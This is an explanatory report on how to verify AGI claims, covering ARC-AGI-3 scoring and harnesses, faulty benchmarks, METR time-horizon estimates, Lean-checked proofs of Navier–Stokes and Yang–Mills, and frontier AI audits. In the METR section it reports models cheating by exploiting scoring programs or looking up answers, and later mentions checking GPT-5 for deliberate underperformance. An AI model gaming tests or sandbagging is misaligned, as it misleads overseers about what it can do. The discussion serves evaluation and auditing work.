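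A model can score above 100% on a level by beating the human, which helps make up for a slow level elsewhere, but it cannot score more than 100% on a game. The published explanation gives a maximum of 115% per level, but the formula caps the ratio at 1.15 *before* squaring it, which would allow 132%. A reviewer should check the scoring code to see which limit applies.

When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game finished it. In the data that accompany ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. The typical human in the formula is the median among those who finished the level, so people who got stuck don't count. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%. A model that scores 50% may therefore be doing about as well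 as an ordinary person, and one that scores 100% is doing much better.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that the formula punishes anything below human level so heavily, and hides so much above it, that it comes close to a yes-or-no test. The complaint about low scores seems exaggerated, since Astra's results in the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. But the formula does hide superhuman results. In one set of runs, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had to report this separately because the score had no room for it.

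### Why Astra has two scores

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It carries forward any notes the model writes to itself in its replies, but the model loses its private reasoning after each action.

OpenAI had complained about this arrangement in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol had to work out the game from scratch on every move. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could look back at no more than 42 screens, while some levels take a person about 50 actions.

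The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it summarises the older parts, a step OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI trains its models to use both features and includes them in ChatGPT. On the public games, the two features raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth.

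ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the costs to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
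| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. This suggests that most of its failures in the Standard harness came from forgetting, not from an inability to work out the rules. The table doesn't separate the two memory features, but a reviewer could run the games with each one alone to see which matters more.

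The table may also explain why OpenAI changed the score it reported for Astra. A draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the score ARC Prize measured at maximum effort. The published post gave 99.99%, close to the 99.9% ARC Prize measured at high effort. OpenAI seems to have switched to the higher of two real results.

The Standard harness is for comparing models from different companies under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests what Astra can do with the memory that OpenAI built for it. The Next Web admits that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

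The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. It doesn't give Astra any tools that the testers lacked, such as the ability to write and run programs. Live Science describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, but The Next Web reports that it uses documented features that any developer can call. Outsiders with access to Astra can therefore try both harnesses on the public games. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and Astra fell well short of that.

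Astra also cost much more than a human tester. Its best run in the Standard harness cost an average of about $475 per game over 55 games, and its best run with the Provider Adapter cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. With 55 games, the margin of error on 62.7% is at most about 13 points either way, if the games are a random sample of all the games ARC Prize might have made. That margin is far too small to explain the gap between Astra and Sol. Other differences in the table are harder to interpret. For example, Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort, and repeating those two runs would show whether the difference was luck. Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, but The Next Web treats ARC Prize's published table as the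 better source.

### What ARC Prize has changed

According to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, ARC Prize changed the scoring on 14 April 2026, about three weeks after the benchmark's launch. It changed the baseline for each level from the second-best human player to the median player, and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize had found that a player's lucky early choice could set a baseline that others could not reach, and that one poor level could pull an otherwise excellent player below 100%.

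ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised the scores of both humans and AI by about half a point. The effect on a much stronger model could be larger. If the second-best player finished a level in 20 actions and the median player in 30, a model that took 30 would have scored 44% under the old rule and would score 100% under the new one. The changes came almost five months before Astra's release, so ARC Prize did not make them in response to Astra's results, and Sol's 7.8% was also calculated under the new rules. But a reviewer who compares Astra with the models tested at launch should score them all the same way. ARC Prize also replaced several of the public games that day, so the reviewer should record which version of each game a model played.

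ARC Prize has also changed its policy on harnesses. In April, it planned to report official scores without any harness beyond a basic prompt, because it thought AGI should not need outside help. After OpenAI published its experiment in July, Chollet accepted that general memory settings were fair, though he warned that different settings for each company created "a potential parity issue". ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses and labels them. This looks like a reasonable correction, but it means a model no longer has a single ARC-AGI-3 score.

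ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its benchmarks are designed to find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. If such tasks exist, AI has not matched people, so a low score is good evidence against AGI. A perfect score shows only that the designers need to look elsewhere for such tasks. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended invention and of whether AI can improve itself.

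### ARC Prize Verified

ARC Prize set up its ARC Prize Verified programme in November 2025, after companies had begun quoting ARC-AGI scores in product launches and pitches to investors. The companies often used different questions and prompts, so readers could not compare their scores. Under the programme, ARC Prize certifies only results it has measured itself on hidden questions, and developers can display a badge next to them.

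The 55 hidden games for commercial models are only semi-private because ARC Prize has to send them to the developer's servers. It requires developers to agree not to keep the data, but it cannot see inside their systems, and it acknowledges that some questions may leak over time. Partly for this reason, it plans to release a new benchmark roughly every year. It also watches the gap between scores on public and hidden games for signs of overfitting. However, ARC Prize describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult in its paper, but describes the public ones as harder in its testing policy. Sol did better on the public games, which is consistent with the paper's description.

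ARC Prize publishes its testing code. It must release a result within 30 days of a model's launch or, if the model is already public, within 30 days of finishing the test. Sponsors, who include AI companies, cannot delay the release. An academic panel reviews the methods. Its current members are Todd Gureckis of New York University, Vishal Misra of Columbia and Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who traced the history of the term "AGI". The panel does not check individual results, so its approval of the programme does not confirm Astra's score.

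The programme doesn't always seem to follow its written rules. Its policy limits the cost of each test of a commercial model on the semi-private games to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more. According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also shows only systems that cost less than $10,000. ARC Prize published the true costs, but a certifier should update its rules before making exceptions to them.

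### Faulty questions and cheating models

A reviewer can follow every step correctly and still get a misleading score if the benchmark is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most widely quoted programming tests, gives a model real bug reports from open-source software and runs automatic tests on its fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that the training data of frontier models included some of the benchmark's problems.

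The 138 audited problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, which therefore has 500. If 59.4% of the 138 were faulty, that is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to those, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that looked suspicious. Faulty tests lower models' scores and leaked problems raise them, but the two errors don't reliably cancel out. A model that has memorised the expected fix can pass a faulty test that an honest programmer would fail. Moving to a new benchmark helps only if someone inspects that one too, as OpenAI did in the same year with SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark.

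Mathematics tests can contain errors too, even though their problems have definite answers. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. The corrected version has 43 problems in its hardest tier, down from 50. If the answer key is wrong for 10% of the problems on a test, a perfect mathematician will score 90%, and a model that scores 95% has probably learned some of the wrong answers. Scores on the old and new versions are not comparable. A model that solved 30 problems in the original tier would have scored 60%, and the same 30 solutions would score about 70% on the new tier if Epoch kept all of those problems and didn't change their answers.

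A model can also cheat by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program or looking up the answer instead of doing the task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found this problem in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon". A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by testing the model on tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating.

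Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It cheats in 30, succeeds without cheating in 40 and fails in the other 30. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, so its time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If the tester leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. In the last two cases the time horizon is longer than 16 hours, and it may be much longer, because the curve is fitted to few very long tasks. METR had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

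Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for an AGI claim, because an employer would not accept a faked result. This may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. A reviewer should therefore publish all three figures and say how often the model cheated.

### What a correct score leaves open

Even a flawless test may be too short to support a claim about work. People who finished an ARC-AGI-3 game usually did so in about eight minutes, but an employee has to keep learning for months, deal with interruptions and notice when the instructions no longer make sense. METR's tasks are longer, but a time horizon of 11.3 hours means the model fails half the time on tasks of that length, and few employers would accept that failure rate from an accountant. A reviewer would want to know how often the model succeeds when it repeats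 the same task, how serious its failures are and whether it detects them.

The tasks may also have little to do with the claim. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and ARC-AGI-3 contains none. Artificial Analysis tested Astra on GDPval-AA, the variant of OpenAI's workplace test in which models compete against one another. Astra's rating was roughly 80 Elo points lower than that of Sol, the model it replaced, according to The Next Web. With that gap, Astra would be expected to win only about 39% of comparisons with Sol. On another test, of long office projects, Astra's rating rose by about the same amount. A verdict on Astra's usefulness at work can therefore depend heavily on which tasks the tester picks.

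## Checking discoveries offered as evidence

Companies support large claims with mathematical proofs and laboratory findings as well as benchmark scores, partly because a model can get a high benchmark score by remembering the answers, which is impossible for a problem that nobody has solved. A reviewer has to find out whether the result is correct, whether it is new, how much of it the AI did, how many attempts failed, and whether the released system could repeat it.

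In October 2025 OpenAI employees announced results that were correct but not new. Kevin Weil, a manager there, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Weil had relied on a website run by another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, which listed the problems as "open". According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

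An email to Bloom would have prevented the mistake. But the episode was a poor predictor of what later models could do. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* mentioned the earlier claim, but this time the problem had not already been solved.

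### What Lean guarantees

Most of OpenAI's larger claims in 2026 came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. If the code compiles, the final statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the code. Reviewers can compile it themselves, so they don't have to trust the author. They should also search for the keyword "sorry", which lets an author skip a step, and for extra axioms, which could assume the conclusion.

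Lean cannot determine whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. For example, nobody has proved that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, despite centuries of attempts. If a programmer accidentally defined "prime" as "odd", Lean would accept a very short proof, because every even number is the sum of two odd numbers. A person who understands the problem therefore has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on, which together are usually much shorter than the proof.

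A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that an accompanying written proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. Astra found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof, so the code compiled even though the written proof was wrong.

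### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026, five days after Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the velocity of an incompressible fluid with a density of 1, p is its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so such a "blow-up" would mean that the equations no longer described real fluids.

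OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up while its energy stays finite. For any motion, the equation gives the force needed to produce it. When the velocity u grows without limit, the force f usually does too, but in OpenAI's solution the enormous terms cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. The proof also has to rule out a second, well-behaved flow under the same force.

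The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any of four statements. OpenAI claims to have proved two of them, "C" and "D", which allow an outside force. The fluid in its proof starts at rest, so it wouldn't move without that force. The result doesn't settle whether a fluid can blow up without one, but the prize problem doesn't require that.

Most mathematicians seem to accept the theorem. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that, because the Lean code compiled, few of them think the proof is wrong. The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof when International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* covered the announcement.

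The 166-page written proof is less well supported, because Bastounis and his colleagues found that it doesn't match the Lean version. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. At another step, the two versions use different arguments and reach different bounds on the effect of pressure. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

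This affects which system deserves the credit. OpenAI says its internal model found the solution in about 88 hours and Astra then spent 17 hours on the Lean version. If Astra replaced some of the arguments, it did more than translate. It may have repaired gaps in the internal model's work, as it did with the faulty factorisation.

People also contributed. OpenAI's staff started the project on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They told some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. According to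 OpenAI, no person supplied the central mathematical idea, but the staff did much of a research director's work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the agents "autonomous" but also says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had solved a different version of the Euler problem using AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. Buckmaster told NPR he believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American (2026) that "we did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models". OpenAI also says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it cannot rule out that "de-identified data"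 from their use of its products helped improve its models. A reviewer could investigate whether the pair's work reached the agents by reading the prompts and the copy of the internet that the agents could search. Checking whether the pair's data helped improve the models would require access to the training data.

OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and on 8 September announced a solution to only one. NPR estimates from OpenAI's public prices that this solution cost $6–10 million in computing and the whole effort $15–20 million. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the work until the model is released. Even then, a repeat would prove little unless OpenAI had kept the version from early September, because later versions could have been trained on the published proof.

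### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results it considered significant into 372 families, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis.

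The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. The number needing correction could rise above these 17, since experts had barely started reading. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries about the proofs without Lean versions.

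For those proofs, the number of failed attempts affects how far a reader should trust the successes. Suppose a model correctly solves 5% of 4,000 problems and produces a convincing but wrong proof for 5% of the rest. It will produce 200 correct proofs and 190 wrong ones, so almost half of its apparent successes will be false. If it correctly solves 50%, with the same error rate on the rest, only about 5% will be false. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. A valid Lean proof of the right statement is correct however many failures preceded it, but the failures still matter when using the proof to judge the model's ability.

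The published numbers give only a rough success rate. If each family answered exactly one problem, the rate would be about 9%. But a family may cover several problems, and OpenAI left out results it thought insignificant.

It is also unclear who chose the questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of them itself, because they seemed too specialised or too contrary to expert opinion for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. Inventing a good question is impressive, but answering one that nobody had asked is not evidence that the model can do what experts have tried and failed to do.

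OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland replied that people should treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families and did not publish its prompts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the work on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture did not follow the usual procedure. These results are among the most striking, and one prompt may not have produced them.

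Engadget says OpenAI's mathematics advisory group confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group did not endorse them. The International Business Times account is more plausible because OpenAI had consulted the group about how to release the work.

AI proofs can also use earlier researchers' ideas without crediting them. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, one mathematician describes finding very similar ideas in the literature that an AI had not credited, and says that this would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew of them. The 722 manuscripts may cite other authors better. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the ones he looked at did. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that, for a later set of results,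 OpenAI asked outside experts to make sure that earlier researchers got credit, and said it would not seek academic credit for its models.

A better test would start with questions from outsiders. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants one week to solve ten research-level questions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts. Mathematicians had written and already solved the questions, so readers knew who had chosen the problems and how many the company had tried. Reviewers could repeat such a test with a released model. If the 722 manuscripts took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, as OpenAI says, a test of 50 new problems would be affordable.

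### Yang–Mills

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but mathematicians have never proved that the theory is free of contradictions. *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* (Douglas, 2004) gives the wording of the prize problem. A solver has to prove that the quantum version of the theory exists in four-dimensional space-time and has a "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle it predicts has a mass above zero.

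On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, but not of the mass gap. It gave the 1,147-page written proof only to five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) lists the others as Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Arthur Jaffe, a founder of the Clay Institute. OpenAI had asked Gross to form the group, a problem discussed in the section after next.

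On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they had checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines of code, matched the problem. They published the code but still withheld the written proof, saying "we do not claim to fully understand" it. This was a reasonable basis for affirming a theorem, because Lean can check the steps without anyone understanding them. But the physicists themselves had judged only whether the code matched the problem.

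Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University who often criticises hype in physics, disputed this match on his blog. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the prize problem, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit. Researchers typically construct such a theory as the limit of a sequence of approximations. A compactness argument proves that some of the approximations approach a limit, but not that there is only one limit or that it behaves as it should. For example, half the terms of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on approach 0, and the other half approach 1.

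Woit's objection seems strong if OpenAI claims to have solved the existence half of the prize problem. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the accompanying paper says it does not prove that the limit is unique or that the mass gap exists. The theorem could still be correct and important. Jaffe helped write the exclusion and served on the panel, so a reviewer should ask him whether the exclusion applies, which can't be checked in Lean.

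Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the physicists had released the written proof by 26 November, after complaints about the secrecy. The proof covers more than pure Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI had also claimed to prove the existence of a "unified completion of the Standard Model", physicists' main theory of particles. Woit objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model, and calls the claim fraudulent. He says he has only looked at the text quickly, but other physicists can now check his objection. He also reports that the panel's assessments of the additional material were still highly incomplete.

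The proof also builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten, who told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone", thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If so, the AI's main contribution was to carry out a very long and difficult plan that people already had. According to Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), Alpöge and Ethan Sussman also say they have an existence proof in four dimensions, but it runs to tens of thousands of unchecked pages.

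### Claude and the enzyme system

A laboratory finding is harder to verify, because biology has no equivalent of Lean. Reuters reported that on 23 September 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions). The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

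Another laboratory would have to repeat the experiments to check whether the finding is correct. That can take months, and a failure may only mean that the second laboratory did something differently. A successful repeat would confirm that the enzymes work as described, but would not show who discovered them.

Claude's contribution depends on what the Copenhagen group told it. Claude may have added little if the researchers supplied the central finding, but its contribution could be substantial if they supplied data and it noticed something they had missed for four years. "Helped" could describe either case. If the researchers shared the findings in conversations with Claude, they may have their own copies of those conversations, which a reviewer could compare with Anthropic's records and the group's laboratory notes. That would make the claim easier to check than in the Navier–Stokes dispute,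 where OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

A search of published papers might not show whether the finding was new, because scientists often work for years before publishing. A reviewer should also ask the few groups that study similar enzymes whether they already knew of it, as OpenAI should have asked Bloom about the Erdős problems.

### Do these discoveries show general intelligence?

The case that they do is based partly on their range. A chess program only plays chess, but OpenAI's model has produced apparent results in number theory, computer science and mathematical physics. Its successes also include problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Douglas said the release of the 722 manuscripts began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics, according to Infobae. Many people in the industry expect mathematics to lead to broader abilities. In Quanta Magazine's *The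 AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University says companies are interested in mathematics because they see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

Sceptics can reply that mathematics suits AI unusually well. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told Head Topics that the Yang–Mills proof had a fixed target and an existing strategy, and that a computer could check the answer line by line. A company can let thousands of agents try such a problem and automatically discard the failed attempts. A manager deciding whom to hire has no such checker and may not learn for a year whether the decision was good.

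Large budgets clearly helped with Navier–Stokes, but they explain less about the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 from an internal version of Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000. That figure doesn't include training the model or the work of the people who helped prepare the manuscripts, and it may also leave out failed attempts at other problems. Even so, it is hard to attribute the ten results mainly to brute force.

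The quality of the writing is a better reason for doubt. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the 722 manuscripts "AI slop", and James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Mathematicians are supposed to explain their ideas so that others can use them, so a system that can prove a theorem but not explain it can do only part of their job.

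These discoveries are strong evidence that OpenAI's best models can reason about difficult, precisely stated problems, but much weaker evidence of AGI under the definitions considered earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics only 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 already scored all 10. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work, of which research mathematics is a tiny part.

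A discovery in a field without a fixed target would be more convincing. Jonathan Shock, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town, told Head Topics that physicists don't agree on what they would need to prove to unify quantum mechanics with gravity. An AI that made progress there would have to work out what the problem was. Reviewers would also find its answer much harder to check.

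## Inspecting the company from inside

A reviewer needs access to a company's records and staff to learn how often a model failed before it succeeded, what it trained on and how much people helped, so the company has to agree to the review. Outsiders can't learn these things by re-running a test or compiling a Lean proof. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR, the non-profit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, what METR called unprecedented access to internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then removed most of the key evidence from the public report.

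### What only the company can show

A company's best model is often one that nobody outside has used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Results from these internal models rule out the argument that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue this, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors).

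Companies can also use far more computing power on a task than their customers do. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, puts the difference at something like 10,000 times, though this is a loose guess. If a model reached human level only with that much computing power, customers could not verify that it had.

Reviewers with access to training records could search the data for the test questions and close imitations of them, which would settle many arguments about contamination. Logs of failed runs would show how selective the published results are. For example, a reviewer with the full log behind OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts could count the convincing proofs that turned out to be wrong.

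A company might leave embarrassing runs out of its log, so the reviewer also needs the computing budget. A company that has 100,000 chips and spends 30 days testing a model has 72 million chip-hours to account for. If the logged runs total 60 million, the reviewer can ask about the other 12 million. The chips may have been idle, under repair, or running a test that went badly.

Interviews can uncover things that nobody wrote down, such as who suggested the idea that made an experiment work. Companies also measure their models on private tests to guide their own decisions. These results may be more reliable than the figures in a launch post, since a company that misjudges its own models wastes money. But the company may have nobody independent whose job is to check them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety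 policies of twelve AI companies and gave seven companies 0% for the involvement of internal auditors. It scored written commitments, so some of the seven may do more than they promise.

### An audit design from January 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for regular inspections of AI companies. Miles Brundage, the lead author, made the ten-task bet with Marcus, and three of his many co-authors work at METR. The paper defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information", which separates an audit from a benchmark run by outsiders.

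The plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. For each one, auditors would first check whether the company's claims are true, then compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its software, its hardware and how it makes decisions. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a public chatbot might refuse every dangerous request while a less restricted version of the same model runs inside the company.

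The auditors would need access to staff, records of decisions, the inner workings of models, the training process, and the allocation of computing power. How much they see would depend on the audit's scope and how confident its conclusion must be. They would choose their own measurements instead of just confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the verdict.

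The conclusions would also go out of date, because a company can change a model, or the software around it, within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when any of them no longer applies.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues created AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for grading audits by how much confidence their verdicts deserve. They developed it for safety and security, but a reviewer could apply it to a claim of AGI.

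**AAL-1** was the best existing practice when the paper came out, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI. The auditor mainly examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 seems to have worked roughly like this. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. For an AGI claim, such an audit could establish a given model's score under the auditor's conditions, but it could not rule out that the company was wrong, or lying, about the training data.

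At **AAL-2**, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues see this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors of an AGI claim could read the logs of every recorded test, search the training data themselves, and ask staff what help they gave. They could catch selective reporting and honest mistakes, but a company that kept a second set of records could probably still fool them.

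At **AAL-3**, auditors make even fewer assumptions and examine all relevant systems and procedures. They might copy logs directly from the company's servers and compare them with the chips' electricity use. Hiding a failed run would then be difficult, because the company would have to falsify several kinds of record consistently.

Only **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception large enough to matter. For an AGI claim, they would have to know that no person was secretly answering the questions and that the company had no undeclared data centre. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons, and they call for research and trials. So even a willing auditor with a generous contract cannot currently certify an AGI claim if the company is determined to cheat.

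Parts of the plan do not fit a claim about capability, since none of the four risks concerns whether a system can do what people can do. A safety auditor can check a company against its own policy or the law, but AGI has no accepted standard. An auditor of an AGI claim would need a definition and a pass mark that the company had registered beforehand.

A company that announces AGI benefits if its model looks strong, so an auditor should also check for dishonest exaggeration, including leaked test questions, hidden human help and omitted failures. The incentive is usually the reverse in a safety audit, which is why METR checked whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. An auditor with enough access could also compare what the company tells investors about its models with what it tells safety reviewers.

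The rest of the plan also works well for AGI claims. Verifying one requires an auditor who can examine unreleased models, choose the tests, track the computing budget and set an expiry date for the verdict.

### METR at Anthropic

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's safety documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions and answered further questions. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

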